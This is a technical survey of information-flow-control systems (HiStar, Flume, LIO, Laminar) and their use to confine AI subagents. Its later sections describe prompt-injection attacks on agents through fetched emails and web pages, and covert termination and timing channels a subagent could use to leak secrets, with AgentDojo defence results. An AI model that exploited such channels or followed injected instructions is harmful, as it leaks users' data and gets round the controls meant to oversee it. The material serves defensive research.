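### What a tainted child can report

Unix notifies a parent process when its child exits. In HiStar, a child may have a taint that its parent neither has nor owns, and then even telling the parent that the child has exited is a forbidden information flow. Labelled programming languages have a similar problem, because an observer can learn something from whether a computation ends.

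HiStar's Unix library handles this with untainting gates, which leak certain facts deliberately. The category's owner decides whether to create one, and the program that starts a tainted child tells the child where to find it. The gates cover up to three operations:

- **Exit:** the parent shell learns that the child is about to finish, so it can recover the child's storage and show a new command prompt.
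- **Quota adjustment:** the child can have its storage limit changed.
- **File creation:** the child can create a file whose name is visible to untainted programs.

File creation leaks by far the most information, because a malicious program could write a secret into the file names. Zeldovich and colleagues consider this acceptable when the only concern is accidental disclosure. For stricter secrecy, the owner can fix the child's storage limit in advance and reveal only its exit, though a malicious child can still leak information by choosing when to exit.

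A HiStar system that keeps a company's private network separate from the internet allows all three operations. Data from each network gets its own taint at level 2, and a user runs a separate web browser for each network. The system is meant to stop worms and misdirected documents from crossing between the networks, and ordinary programs would be awkward to use if they could not create files or report that they had finished.

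The virus scanner gets no standard untainting gate, because it is the program most likely to be under an attacker's control and it can read all of Bob's data. The wrap program owns *v*, so it can read the scanner's output directly without the gate. It also kills the scanner after a set time to limit how much the scanner can leak through covert channels.

### Leaks through storage, deletion and scheduling

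HiStar makes label changes explicit, but some channels remain open. In *Nickel*, Sigurbjarnarson, Nelson and colleagues (2018) describe NiStar, a kernel based on HiStar that closes several of them. They used an automated theorem prover to show that both its design and its code enforce the flow rules. The proof matters because bug-finding tools had found incorrect or missing checks in HiStar's code.

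One of these channels is storage. A program can fill the available space or leave some free, and another program can observe the difference when it asks for more. HiStar limits individual containers but not the root container that holds them all. NiStar sets the root's limit to the machine's physical memory and accounts exactly for memory in the containers below it.

HiStar and NiStar have different rules for deleting objects. In HiStar, a thread can delete anything in a container it can write to, even if it cannot write to the object. Another thread that can read the object can notice the deletion, which leaks information. Zeldovich and colleagues accepted this leak because only a thread that owns the relevant categories can put a less tainted object in a more tainted container, so an owner has authorized the leak in advance. Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues count it as a covert channel, and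 their system, NiStar, also requires the deleting thread to have permission to write to the object.

Sigurbjarnarson, Nelson and colleagues (2019) acknowledge in *A note on verifying information flow control systems with Nickel* that this stricter rule lets a program create objects that nobody else can delete. The system administrator must then either tolerate these objects or trust a cleanup program with broad powers. HiStar's rule is more useful to a parent that may have to stop a runaway child, because the parent only needs control of the container that the child is in.

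A parent could leak a secret through the number of children it starts, even if every child inherits the parent's full label. In one of the 2018 experiments, a process recorded how long it waited between its turns on the processor while another process repeatedly started and killed 30 children. With a simple scheduler that gave every process an equal turn, the waiting times showed when the children were running. NiStar assigns processor time in fixed slots and applies the flow rule to any program that changes which processes may use a slot. With this scheduler, the waiting times stayed constant.

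NiStar's proof covers single-processor machines and does not cover physical timing. Zeldovich and colleagues had no solution for timing either. Network services have to respond quickly, and a program that can slow them down can send a message to anyone who measures the delay.

Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues also built a small system called NiKOS+, in which information may flow from a process to its descendants but not back or between siblings. A child can therefore receive all of its parent's data but cannot return an answer.

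### The cost of starting a child

Zeldovich and colleagues measured HiStar against Linux and OpenBSD on identical machines with 2.4 GHz processors:

| Test | HiStar | Linux | OpenBSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start and finish a trivial program with fork and exec | 1.35 ms | 0.18 ms | 0.18 ms |
| Do the same with spawn | 0.47 ms | not measured | not measured |
| Scan a 100-megabyte file for viruses | 18.7 s | 18.7 s | 21.2 s |
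| Scan it inside wrap | 18.7 s | not applicable | not applicable |

Fork and exec took more than seven times as long on HiStar as on Linux. Much of the difference comes from building Unix processes out of simpler kernel objects. The test needed 317 system calls on HiStar, compared with 9 on Linux. Linux and OpenBSD also clear memory pages in advance, which HiStar did not yet do.

HiStar's spawn call, which skips copying the parent, made only 127 system calls and ran almost three times as fast as fork and exec. The test also exaggerated the difference between the systems because its programs did not use shared libraries. With shared libraries, it took 0.45 ms on Linux.

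Confinement added no measurable time to the virus scan, because wrap does its setup once and the scanner then runs for many seconds. The setup time would matter more for a server that started a new process for every small request. A language-model subagent usually runs for seconds or minutes, so an extra millisecond at the start would not matter in practice.

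## How Flume sets the labels of a spawned process

Asbestos and HiStar are new operating systems, so their labels protect only software ported to them. Krohn (2008), in *Information flow control for secure web sites*, saw this as the main drawback of information flow control, because programmers had to change how they developed applications. Flume, which Krohn built with colleagues at MIT and UCLA, adds labels to ordinary Linux instead.

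Flume processes are either confined or unconfined. A confined process cannot make most system calls itself. It sends its requests to the reference monitor, a separate program that checks the labels and then makes the call for it. An unconfined process uses Linux as usual, and Flume treats it as able to send any data it has to the network.

### Capabilities and label changes

Alongside its labels S and I, each Flume process has a set O of the *t+* and *t−* capabilities it holds. Some capabilities are global, which means that every process holds them. Whoever creates a tag decides which of its two capabilities become global, and Krohn and colleagues describe three useful choices:

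| Policy | Everyone holds | The creator controls | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export protection | *t+* | *t−* | Any program can read the data, but few can release it |
| Read protection | neither | *t+* and *t−* | Few programs can read the data or release it |
| Integrity protection | *t−* | *t+* | Any program can lose the certificate, but few can grant it |

Read protection does the work of clearance in HiStar.

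As in HiStar, a label changes only when its process asks. The monitor lets a process change a label from L to L′ only if

{L′ − L}+ ∪ {L − L′}− ⊆ O.

The process needs *t+* for each tag *t* it adds (the set L′ − L) and *t−* for each tag *t* it removes (the set L − L′). To change S from {a, b} to {a, c}, a process must hold *c+* and *b−*. The same rule applies to integrity labels.

### What spawn passes on

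Flume's spawn call is the only way to create a new confined process. The caller supplies a command line and an environment (a list of settings for the new program), and may also supply values for S, I and O. If it leaves these out, the child gets copies of the caller's. The monitor accepts supplied values only if the caller could change its own S, I and O to match. S and I must therefore satisfy the rule above. The child's O can contain only capabilities in the caller's O, since a process can give up capabilities but cannot grant itself more for an existing tag.

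By default, a child of a tainted process starts tainted, which is cautious. The default for authority is not cautious, because a caller that holds *t−* and forgets to specify O also gives the child the right to declassify. Baumann and colleagues complain that fork makes the programmer remember what to take away, and the same complaint applies here.

The child inherits no open files, and confined processes may not call fork, which gives the child all of the parent's open files. Flume checks a file's label when a process opens it, but not at each later read or write. If a parent had a public file open for writing and a tainted child inherited it, the child could write secrets there unchecked. Open files can also act as a covert channel, a problem that Krohn and colleagues say Flume shares with IX. On Unix, a parent and child that share an open file after a fork also share the current position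 in it, so one can signal to the other by moving it.

The usual way to connect two Unix processes is to create a pipe and then fork, so that each process has one end. Flume bans fork, so it instead gives the parent one end of the pipe and a random 64-bit token. The parent passes the token to the child through spawn, and the child exchanges it for the other end. All data in the pipe goes through the monitor, which compares the labels at the two ends and silently drops anything that may not flow, so a child can have a pipe to its parent but be unable to send anything through it.

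To start the child, a helper program called the spawner forks, blocks the new process's direct access to most of Linux, and opens the requested program under Flume's usual checks. It then closes all other files, claims the pipes and calls exec. Because Flume checks the program file like any other input, a child that must keep an integrity tag cannot run an uncertified program.

### Bob's shell and editor

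Krohn and colleagues give the example of Bob, who wants to edit a secret file with an editor he has downloaded. The editor might copy the file to a public website. Bob's files have the export-protection tag *b*, so every process holds *b+*. Bob trusts his shell, which also holds *b−*.

The shell has an empty secrecy label and starts the editor with S = {b} and O = {b+}. The monitor allows this because going from {} to {b} requires only b+. The editor can open Bob's file but cannot send anything to the network.

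Suppose that the editor tries to get around this by starting an upload program with an empty secrecy label. Going from {b} to {} requires *b−*, which the editor does not hold, so the monitor refuses. It would refuse even if the editor had not yet opened the file. The editor also cannot start a child that holds *b−*. For the tag *b*, the change rule gives these results:

| Caller | Child with S = {} | Child with S = {b} | Child that holds *b−* |
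|---|---|---|---|
| The shell: S = {}, holds *b−* | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| The editor: S = {b}, lacks *b−* | refused | allowed | refused |
| Another program: S = {}, lacks *b−* | allowed | allowed | refused |

The shell still has to show the editor's output on Bob's terminal, although its own label is empty. Flume makes this possible by relaxing the flow rule for a process that holds both capabilities for a tag. Such a process could raise its label, receive a message and lower its label again, so Flume lets it receive the message without those steps. If D is the set of tags for which a process holds both capabilities, p may send to q when

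S(p) − D(p) ⊆ S(q) ∪ D(q),

and a matching condition holds for integrity. The editor has S = {b} and the shell has *b* in D, so the editor's output can reach the shell.

*Dynamic Intransitive Noninterference Revisited* (2016) presents a similar capability system but deliberately omits this relaxation, because it may let a trusted process declassify data by accident whenever it sends a message. It argues for a layer of control over information like the one sudo provides on Unix, where an administrator's powers stay off until the administrator asks for them.

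Flume uses endpoints to address the same concern. Each file, pipe or network connection that a process has open is an endpoint with its own labels, which by default match the process's labels. To declassify data through an endpoint, the process must first change that endpoint's labels, and it can do so only for tags in D. The shell puts the label {b} on its two pipes to the editor and keeps the label {} on its connection to the terminal. If the shell then tried to give up *b−*, the monitor would refuse and return an error explaining why. The error leaks nothing, because it depends only on the shell's own state.

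The shell's label stays empty after it has read Bob's secrets from the editor, so it can still start an untainted child and put anything on that child's command line. Flume does not inspect the command line, so the shell's own code must keep secrets out of it, as with a HiStar thread that owns a category.

A parent can also use spawn to isolate its children from each other. *DIFC Programs by Automatic Instrumentation* (Harris, Jha and Reps, 2010) describes a web server that creates a new tag *t* for each connection and starts a worker with S = {t} and no capabilities for *t*. Even if an attacker takes over two workers, the workers cannot exchange data directly or through files, because each has a tag that the other lacks. A worker also cannot answer the browser, so the server starts two small trusted programs with each worker, one to carry data in and one to carry it out. The outgoing program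 adds *t* to its label, reads the worker's reply, removes *t* and forwards the reply.

Programmers can easily get such arrangements wrong, and the mistakes are hard to find by testing because Flume may drop a forbidden message without reporting it. Harris and colleagues built a tool that automatically adds the label code to an ordinary program, given a list of flows to forbid and allow. Finding suitable labels is NP-complete, so the worst cases probably take impractically long, but in their experiments the tool found labels within seconds.

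### The certifier and integrity

The same change rule affects integrity labels differently, because keeping an integrity tag benefits a process. Krohn and colleagues give the example of Charlie, an administrator who wants to edit a start-up script. Only a process with the integrity tag *v*, for vendor-certified data, may change the script. Every process holds *v−*, but only a trusted program called the certifier holds *v+*.

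Charlie asks the certifier to run an editor of his choice. The certifier creates a child with I = {v}, and the child gives up *v+* before it runs the editor. While the editor keeps *v*, it can read only certified files, so its own program code, libraries and settings must be certified too. It may drop *v* to read something else, but then it cannot change the script or get the tag back.

The order matters because an editor that still held *v+* could drop *v*, load a library that an attacker had altered, and then add *v* again. Its label would then indicate that only certified data had influenced it, even though it was running the attacker's code.

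The editor can start a helper with I = {} because everyone holds *v−*. The helper can read uncertified files, but the editor cannot receive its output while it keeps *v*. A parent agent that had to keep *v* could likewise send a subagent to search the web, but could not read the subagent's answer until someone with *v+* endorsed it.

The keyboard has an empty integrity label too, so the editor cannot read Charlie's typing directly. A trusted program with *v+* would have to endorse the keystrokes and pass them on.

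### Setlabel programs

A Flume process can start a child with authority that it lacks itself only by starting a setlabel program, whose authority comes from a file. This is Flume's equivalent of a Unix setuid program, which runs with the rights of the program's owner, whoever starts it.

A setlabel file contains a command and a login token, a random string that the monitor exchanges for a particular capability. No process may read the file, since a reader could use the token for other purposes. Any process whose labels would otherwise let it read the file can instead ask the monitor to run the command. The monitor then starts the command with the capability. Typically, the command reads data that its caller could not release and declassifies some result for the caller.

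Krohn and colleagues use a setlabel program to check passwords. It can read the stored password hashes, which are read-protected, and compare them with a submitted password. The programs that call it never need access to the hashes.

Because a caller might be malicious, the file can specify a minimum integrity label and a maximum secrecy label for callers. The first protects the program from untrusted influences in its starting environment. The second limits which kinds of secrets the program could release by mistake.

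For the acquisition case, a company could write a setlabel program that declassifies a search query only if the query is a company name from a fixed list. A parent agent tainted by the file could then start a search without holding the right to declassify. The agent could still leak a little information through its choice of name, so the program would also need to limit the number of searches.

### Waiting for a child

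Unix processes often wait for their children to finish. In Flume, the spawned process is not the caller's child in Linux. Instead, the caller gets a random token that identifies the process. The caller can use this token to wait for the process or send it a signal, but only if the labels permit.

As in HiStar, telling the parent that the child has exited counts as a flow of information. Bob's shell can wait for the editor because it holds both capabilities for *b*. The editor can wait for a helper with the same label as its own. But an untainted program without *b−* that starts a child with S = {b} may not find out whether or when the child has finished.

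*Laminar* (Roy, Porter and colleagues, 2009) describes how Flume and HiStar suppress termination notices to deal with this covert channel. The Laminar system uses the same kinds of labels and capabilities as Flume but leaves the channel open. HiStar's untainting gates are a compromise, since they let the owner of a category choose to reveal a child process's exit.

The same problem affects pipes. If a tainted child stopped reading from an ordinary pipe, the pipe would fill up and make the untainted parent wait to write, which would reveal that the child had stopped. Flume's monitor instead keeps accepting the parent's data and discards whatever doesn't fit in its buffer. The parent can therefore send instructions to a more tainted child but cannot tell whether they arrived.

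### The noninterference proof

In 2009, Krohn and Tromer published a proof that Flume's rules prevent leaks, a property called noninterference. For an export-protection tag *t*, this means that a process with *t* in its secrecy label cannot affect what a process without *t* in its label sees, unless information passes between them through a process that holds *t−*.

Their model splits each process into two halves. The user half can be any program. The kernel half follows fixed rules, and its state consists of S, I and O. User halves can affect each other only through system calls, such as those for creating a tag, changing a label, sending a message or forking.

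Krohn and Tromer then compare two histories of the system that contain the same events at low processes and at processes with *t−*, but may differ in what high processes without *t−* did. They show that after either history, the low processes without *t−* can make the same calls and get the same results. They prove this by checking each system call in turn.

The model includes fork but not spawn. A forked child gets exactly its parent's S, I and O, and can then change its labels under the usual rule. The child can therefore reach any labels that spawn can set, because spawn accepts only values that the caller could have reached.

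Creating a process needs particular care because each new process gets an identification number. If the kernel counted upwards, a high process could send the number k to a low process by forking k times. The low process would fork before and after, then infer k from the gap between its children's numbers. Choosing numbers at random from a shared pool prevents this attack but still breaks the strict definition, because a low process can no longer get a number that a high process has used.

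Krohn and Tromer solve this by calculating each number from the S, I and O of the process that forks, together with a fresh value, using a secret random function that never gives the same output twice. High and low processes then draw from separate sets of numbers. New tags are named the same way. Otherwise, a high process could signal a 1 by creating a tag with a global *t+*, and a low process that guessed the tag's name could check whether the tag existed by trying to add it to its own label.

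Since a guess might succeed, the theorem guarantees noninterference with probability at least 1 − 2^−ε, where the administrator chooses ε. For ε = 100 and at most 2^80 operations, names and numbers must be 320 bits long. *Dynamic Intransitive Noninterference Revisited* notes that this kind of definition is much more complicated than the usual one, though its own simpler framework leaves process creation to future work.

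The theorem applies to the model, which differs from the Flume software. For instance, the software picks process numbers at random from one large pool. In the model, there is no wait call and a process that exits has no visible effect on others, so the proof does not cover termination notices. It also does not cover the processor, memory or disk. Krohn and Tromer did the proof by hand, whereas the later proof for NiStar is machine-checked and covers the kernel's code.

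They also use the model to explain what is wrong with Asbestos. Their attack with n helper processes requires only a system that taints receivers automatically and lets processes fork and send messages, so even a bug-free Asbestos kernel would allow it. Flume's specification contains no such channel, so a careful programmer has a chance of building a secure version. This is an advantage over Asbestos, although receive labels protected OKWS from most of the problem.

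### The wiki

To test Flume on existing software, Krohn and colleagues adapted MoinMoin, a wiki with 91,000 lines of Python. MoinMoin lets the author of a page choose who may read or change it. Its code checks read permission in 41 places and write permission in 19, and forgetting one check can expose a private page.

In the Flume version, FlumeWiki, a small trusted program called wikilaunch handles each request. It uses the user's login to obtain the user's capabilities, then spawns a new copy of the wiki code. For a read request, the copy starts with the secrecy tags of the user and of every group whose pages the user may read, but without any of the capabilities to remove them. It sends the finished page through a pipe to wikilaunch, which has those capabilities and passes the page to the user's browser.

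For a write request, the copy starts with only the tag that protects the page's directory. If it is also write-protected, wikilaunch gives the copy the capability needed to change the directory's files. The copy therefore cannot save text from one group's private pages in a page that another group can read.

FlumeWiki can also control plug-ins, which site administrators download from third parties. Normally, wikilaunch starts the wiki code with an integrity tag that only the original FlumeWiki files have. If the code drops the tag to load a plug-in, wikilaunch can no longer receive the code's output. So users can be sure that no plug-in has affected a page, unless the page's name shows that it allows plug-ins.

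The port required about 1,000 lines of new code for wikilaunch and changes to about 1,000 lines of MoinMoin. The Apache web server and the Python interpreter needed no changes. Krohn and colleagues found that their copy of MoinMoin contained two known bugs that let users bypass page permissions. Both bugs remained in FlumeWiki, but Flume stopped them from revealing private data.

Flume's developers also discovered a new leak in MoinMoin. Bob could find out whether a secret page named "ReasonsToFireBob" existed by trying to create a page with that name. Flume's rules forced them to design FlumeWiki without this leak. The rules also broke several features, including the search index and hit counters, because these pass information between users through shared files. Each feature would need its own declassifier.

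The site's security now depends on Flume instead of the wiki code. The monitor has about 14,000 lines of code, and Flume's other trusted parts bring the total to about 21,500. The Linux kernel must also be free of bugs that would give an attacker full control of the machine. HiStar needs less trusted code, since its whole kernel is smaller than Flume's additions to Linux.

FlumeWiki was noticeably slower than the original:

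| Measure | MoinMoin | FlumeWiki |
|---|---|---|
| Read requests per second | 33.2 | 18.8 |
| Write requests per second | 16.9 | 11.1 |
| Time for one read | 117 ms | 156 ms |
| Time for one write | 237 ms | 278 ms |

Reads per second fell by 43% and writes per second by 34%. Most of the extra time came from starting a fresh Python program for every request. Python opens or looks up hundreds of files as it loads its modules, and each of these calls goes through the monitor. The calls added 28 of the 39 extra milliseconds for a read.

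Krohn and colleagues suggest avoiding this overhead by keeping one Python process running for each combination of S, I and O, much as Asbestos keeps an event process for each user. Successive requests with the same labels would then share memory, which the flow rule allows.

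## Labelled subtasks in LIO and Language-Based Agent Control

Asbestos, HiStar and Flume label whole processes or threads, so a program must start another process or thread to keep a secret apart from its other work. LIO, a Haskell library, can confine taint to one part of a program. Stefan, Russo and colleagues (2012) describe LIO in *Flexible Dynamic Information Flow Control in the Presence of Exceptions* and credit Asbestos and HiStar as its inspiration. *Language-Based Agent Control* uses LIO to run AI subagents.

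### A label that rises with each read

In Haskell, a function's type shows whether the function can have side effects, such as writing to a file or sending a message. Ordinary side effects have the type IO. LIO has its own type for side effects, and its operations check labels before they act. Untrusted code must have the LIO type, so the compiler rejects any ordinary IO operation in it. LIO can therefore enforce its label checks as a library, without a new language or operating system.

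A running program has a current label L and a clearance C. The current label covers everything the program can use directly. When the program reads data with label l, its label rises to L ⊔ l, and LIO refuses the read if the new label would exceed C. The program may write to a place with label l only if

L ⊑ l ⊑ C.

The label rises automatically, as in Asbestos, but only when the program itself reads something. Another program cannot raise it by sending an unwanted message, so the heartbeat attack on Asbestos does not work here.

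LIO accepts any lattice of labels. The main example from Stefan and colleagues uses labels of the form ⟨S, I⟩, where S and I are logical formulas about users or other sources of authority. S specifies whose consent is needed to see the data, and I specifies who vouches for it. Data may flow from ⟨S₁, I₁⟩ to ⟨S₂, I₂⟩ if S₂ implies S₁ and I₁ implies I₂. The join of the two labels is ⟨S₁ ∧ S₂, I₁ ∨ I₂⟩.

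In the example, a system for reviewing conference papers gives the reviews of paper 1 the label ⟨R₁, R₁⟩ and those of paper 2 the label ⟨R₂, R₂⟩. A program that reads both sets ends up with the label ⟨R₁ ∧ R₂, R₁ ∨ R₂⟩. It can no longer write to either set, because neither R₁ nor R₂ alone implies R₁ ∧ R₂. A reviewer assigned to both papers can still review both, but has to finish writing about the first before reading other people's reviews of the second.

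### Sealing the result of a subtask

A program that reads from many sources may soon be unable to write anywhere useful. LIO therefore lets programs hold sealed values, each with its own label. A program can store a sealed value or pass it to another function, and the program's label rises only if it opens the value.

An operation called toLabeled runs a subtask and seals its result:

1. The caller, whose label is L, chooses a label l for the result. LIO requires L ⊑ l ⊑ C.
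2. The subtask starts at L. Its own label rises as it reads, but it may not read anything above l.
3. When the subtask finishes, LIO seals the result with the label l and puts the current label back to L.
4. If the caller later opens the result, its label rises to L ⊔ l.

The caller has to choose l in advance because any program can look at the label on a sealed value without becoming tainted. If that label depended on what the subtask had read, the subtask could leak a secret by choosing what to read.

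The conference system uses toLabeled when a reviewer adds a comment to a paper's reviews. The operation shows the reviewer none of the existing text, so it does not raise the reviewer's label.

In process terms, a subtask inherits its caller's label when it starts, and its taint reaches the caller only if the caller opens the answer. This does not help an agent that has already read the confidential acquisition file, because any search it starts with toLabeled also begins with the file's taint. The agent would do better to read the file inside toLabeled and remain untainted. It could then search the web, but the company's name would be in a sealed value. Unless the user had mentioned the name in the original request, someone would still have to declassify it.

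Errors need similar treatment. Suppose a program writes "true" to a public variable, runs a subtask that fails if a secret bit is 1, and then writes "false" to the same variable. If the failure stopped the program, the second write would never happen and the variable would hold the secret bit. LIO prevents this by catching every error inside toLabeled and sealing it in place of the result. The error reappears only when the caller opens the value, and by then the caller has taken on the taint.

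### What a caller learns by waiting

A subtask that never finishes is harder to deal with, because toLabeled makes the caller wait for it. *Addressing Covert Termination and Timing Channels in Concurrent Information Flow Systems* (Stefan, Russo and colleagues, 2012) describes a malicious app that tries to learn whether a victim has written to a particular person. Its subtask searches the victim's messages and loops forever if it finds that person's name. Otherwise the subtask finishes, and the app writes "clean" to a public channel. If the word never appears, anyone watching the channel knows that the victim wrote to that person, even though the app's own label stayed clean throughout.

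The same trick can reveal a number. A program guesses 0, 1, 2 and so on, publishes each wrong guess, and hangs on the right one. With only one thread it can hang only once, so a 16-bit secret can take up to 65,536 guesses. Many designers, including those of the original LIO, considered this channel too slow to matter and proved only that a program leaks nothing if it finishes.

Threads make the leak much faster, since a program can start one thread for each bit of the secret and let each hang or finish separately. They also allow leaks through timing. In Stefan and colleagues' example, one thread waits briefly and writes "y" to a public channel. Another runs a sealed subtask and then writes "es". If the subtask finds the name in the victim's messages, it pauses for longer than the first thread waits, so the output on the channel is "yes" instead of "esy".

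A parent agent that waits for a subagent is in the same position. Even if it never opens the sealed answer, its next action shows that the subagent has finished and roughly how long it took.

### Labelled fork and wait

Stefan and colleagues replace toLabeled with two operations, lFork and lWait. lFork starts the subtask in a new thread and immediately gives the caller a handle for the future result. The caller keeps running and can detect whether the subtask has finished only by calling lWait, which raises the caller's label to the label of the result before waiting.

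This stops both attacks. The app now writes "clean" whether or not its subtask hangs, and secret data no longer delays the thread that writes "es". If the app calls lWait first, its label rises and it can no longer write to the public channel. Stefan and colleagues proved that the new version protects secrets even when threads never finish. For this reason, the Hackage documentation for *lio-0.1.1* strongly recommends the new operations over toLabeled.

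The caller still chooses the result's label when it starts the subtask. According to Hackage's *LIO.Concurrent*, if the subtask ends with a label above the chosen one, any thread that waits for it gets an error, and learning of this error may also raise that thread's label.

Labelled waiting is more flexible than Flume's limits on waiting for a tainted child, and it needs no deliberate leak like HiStar's untainting gates. But learning that a subtask has finished taints the parent as much as reading its answer. A parent agent that checked whether a web search had failed, so that it could try another, would become untrusted itself. It could instead start several searches at once and finish the work that needed a clean label before looking at any of them.

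Someone outside the program can still measure when its messages arrive. LIO can limit this timing leak by releasing output at regular intervals. Each time the program misses a scheduled release, LIO lengthens the interval, for example from one millisecond to two. An observer learns something from the timing only when the interval changes.

The problem recurs inside the program when threads run on several processor cores. In *Foundations for Parallel Information Flow Control Runtime Systems*, Vassena, Soeller and colleagues put a secret thread and a public thread on one core and a second public thread on another. If the secret thread stops, the public thread beside it gets the whole core and writes messages twice as fast. The second public thread compares that speed with its own, which reveals the secret. Their attacks leaked about two bits per second.

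Their solution is a version of LIO in which a parent gives each child a fixed share of its own processor time and memory. The parent gets the share back only when it kills the child, not when the child stops by itself. A parent must be able to kill a child at any time, but a parent with more taint than its child could leak a secret by doing so. A thread therefore may not raise its label once it has started other threads, and every child is at least as tainted as its parent. An agent system with this rule would have to read the acquisition file before starting any subagents, and all of them would inherit the file's taint.

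### Laminar's security regions

Laminar, the Java system that leaves the termination channel open, also confines taint to part of a program. Programmers mark blocks of code as security regions. Outside these regions, a thread always has an empty label and cannot access labelled data. When a thread enters a region, it takes on the labels written at the top of the block, if it has the right to add them. It can keep some or all of its capabilities but cannot gain any by entering.

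A region's labels are fixed, whereas the label inside toLabeled rises as the subtask reads. A thread can change labels only by entering a nested region. In Roy and colleagues' example, a calendar server reads Alice's schedule in a region labelled for Alice and Bob, then uses a nested region to remove Alice's tag from the list of common meeting times.

At the end of a region, Laminar restores the thread's earlier labels, even if the thread has no right to declassify anything. This is safe only if no information about what happened inside reaches the code outside, apart from whether the region finished. A region may therefore end only by reaching its last line, and Laminar suppresses any error that the region does not handle itself. The results stay in labelled objects that the outer code cannot open.

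Unlike taint, a new capability that a thread receives inside a region stays with the thread afterwards by default. A subagent that worked this way could return without its taint but with new rights, such as a permission a user approved while it ran.

Programmers can add regions to existing software fairly easily. In four case studies, Roy and colleagues changed less than 10% of each program's code, and the programs ran between 1% and 56% slower.

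### Running a subagent inside toLabeled

*Language-Based Agent Control*, first released in May 2026, presents a system now called ELBA in which a language model acts by writing Haskell programs. The developer calls the function `agent` with a prompt, a list of operations the model may use, and the required result type. The model writes a program, and ELBA runs it only if it has that type. Otherwise, ELBA sends the type error back to the model, which tries again.

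The type limits the agent's authority. If the required result is a plain number, the agent's program can calculate but cannot have side effects. If the result has LIO's type, the program can use LIO operations, all of which check labels. A program can also call a subagent, and the type-checker holds the subagent to the limits on its parent. The parent may impose a narrower type but not a wider one. Similarly, an agent with access to a folder can limit a subagent to one file in that folder.

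A subagent sees only its instructions and a string of data, not the parent's code or variables. But it runs as part of the parent's computation, so it starts with the parent's current label. Its label can therefore be heavily tainted even when its context is almost empty.

When a parent calls a subagent directly, anything the subagent reads also raises the parent's label, unless the parent makes the call inside toLabeled. In that case, the parent receives a sealed value and its label doesn't change. APPA applies much the same idea to branches of an agent's conversation.

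Inside toLabeled, the subagent keeps all its tools after it reads untrusted data, but each tool checks the current label. For example, when a program downloads a page from an unknown website, the integrity part of its label changes to name that website. The program can still read pages and compute, but if it tries to write to a place that accepts only data the user has vouched for, LIO stops it with an error.

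These label checks cannot limit a task to one payment. *Language-Based Agent Control* suggests that linear types, which can restrict a program to using a value exactly once, could provide permissions that work only once.

### The direct message

The paper's main example of a sealed subagent is an agent that has to send someone a direct message summarizing an email. The email is at a web address that comes from an untrusted source. The agent proceeds as follows:

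1. It starts a subagent inside toLabeled.
2. The subagent fetches the email, which taints the subagent's label, and writes a draft message.
3. The agent receives the draft as a sealed value. Its own label has not changed.
4. The agent calls the tool sendDM with the name of the recipient and the sealed draft.

The sendDM tool first checks that the agent's current label is untainted. The recipient's name is an ordinary value, so only the agent's label can show whether an attacker may have influenced it. If the agent had opened the draft, an instruction in the email could have changed the recipient, and sendDM would not send the draft. If the check passes, the tool opens the draft using a privilege that the agent never holds, then sends it.

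An attacker who controls the email therefore cannot choose who gets the message but can still choose much of what it says. An injected instruction might make the draft ask the recipient for a password, and both of sendDM's checks would pass. The recipient would need some sign that the text came from an outside source.

Secrecy depends on the label the agent chose for the result. If this label allowed the subagent to read the confidential acquisition terms as well as the email, an injected instruction could make the subagent put those terms in the draft. The sendDM tool would then have to check that the recipient was allowed to see them. A result label that excludes the terms is safer, because the subagent then cannot read them.

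### Comparison with the two-model pattern

*Language-Based Agent Control* argues that sealed subagents generalize an earlier pattern, in which a privileged model with tools never sees untrusted data and a quarantined model without tools reads it. To reproduce this pattern in ELBA, the parent gives the subagent a type with no side effects, runs it inside toLabeled, and passes the sealed answer to a tool without opening it. The two-model pattern is then the special case in which the subagent has no tools, so the claim is correct about which programs each design can express.

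The extra freedom helps in the email example. A quarantined model cannot fetch the email, so the privileged side must fetch it and pass on the contents. In ELBA, the subagent can fetch the email, follow a link in it and fetch another page, without the parent seeing any of the addresses.

But the general version loses the simplest protection of the original, in which the quarantined model has no tools and so cannot misuse one, however badly the tools are written. A subagent with tools is safe only if every tool makes the right label check, which makes the trusted computing base larger. The tool policies in the paper's test were only two to six lines each, but a developer who forgot a check on one tool would expose that tool to every injected instruction.

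Using toLabeled also brings back the termination leak. An attacker who controls a web page could keep the subagent busy forever, so the parent's later actions would never happen. The two-model pattern has a similar weakness whenever the privileged side waits for an answer, but a subagent that can call tools and start further subagents has many more ways to delay. Labelled fork and wait would close the leak, and this looks like a manageable change because ELBA uses LIO as its library.

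*Language-Based Agent Control* includes a proof that calling a model does not weaken the guarantees of the programming language. The proof replaces each agent call with an ordinary function that gets a program from the model, checks its type and runs it. Any guarantee that holds for all well-typed programs therefore still holds, whatever the model writes. Because subagents can start their own subagents, the proof uses induction on the number of levels remaining. The proof carries over the guarantees of the underlying library but cannot improve them, so a version of LIO that leaks information through termination will also leak it in ELBA.

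*Language-Based Agent Control* treats a file path as a capability, which an agent can pass on but cannot forge. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which describes another language for agents, classifies such capability tracking as a form of integrity control. This fits the sendDM example, where the tool must check whether someone trustworthy chose the recipient. Authority and taint are still different, since a subagent can have the right to call a tool and fail that tool's label check.

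### Test results

The paper compares ELBA with CaMeL, a system based on the two-model pattern, on the Slack tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. There are 21 ordinary tasks and 5 attacks, which make 105 combinations. Without any attack, the systems completed the following numbers of tasks:

| Model | ELBA, no policies | ELBA, with policies | CaMeL, no policies | CaMeL, with policies |
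|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16 | 9 | 16 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 16 | 10 | 17 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 14 | 8 | 13 | 4 |

With policies on, ELBA completed more tasks than CaMeL for every model. The sample of 21 tasks is small, but the difference was also clear in the 105 attacked combinations. With Opus 4.7 and the benchmark's standard attack, for example, ELBA completed 52 and CaMeL completed 24. ELBA can write another program after looking at data, whereas CaMeL writes a single program in advance. The extra model calls meant that ELBA took about three times as long.

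Both systems completed many fewer tasks when the policies were on. Some Slack tasks require actions that a secure policy forbids, such as forwarding text from an untrusted channel to a user mentioned in that text. A real product could ask the user to approve these actions.

These attacks say little about the value of labels, because both systems resisted all of them even without policies. A separate adversarial test of ELBA is more informative. It ran all 105 combinations seven times for each model:

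| Model | Attacks resisted, no policies | Attacks resisted, with policies | Tasks completed, no policies | Tasks completed, with policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.8% | 100% | 71.2% | 47.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.6% | 100% | 75.8% | 42.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.5% | 100% | 75.9% | 46.0% |
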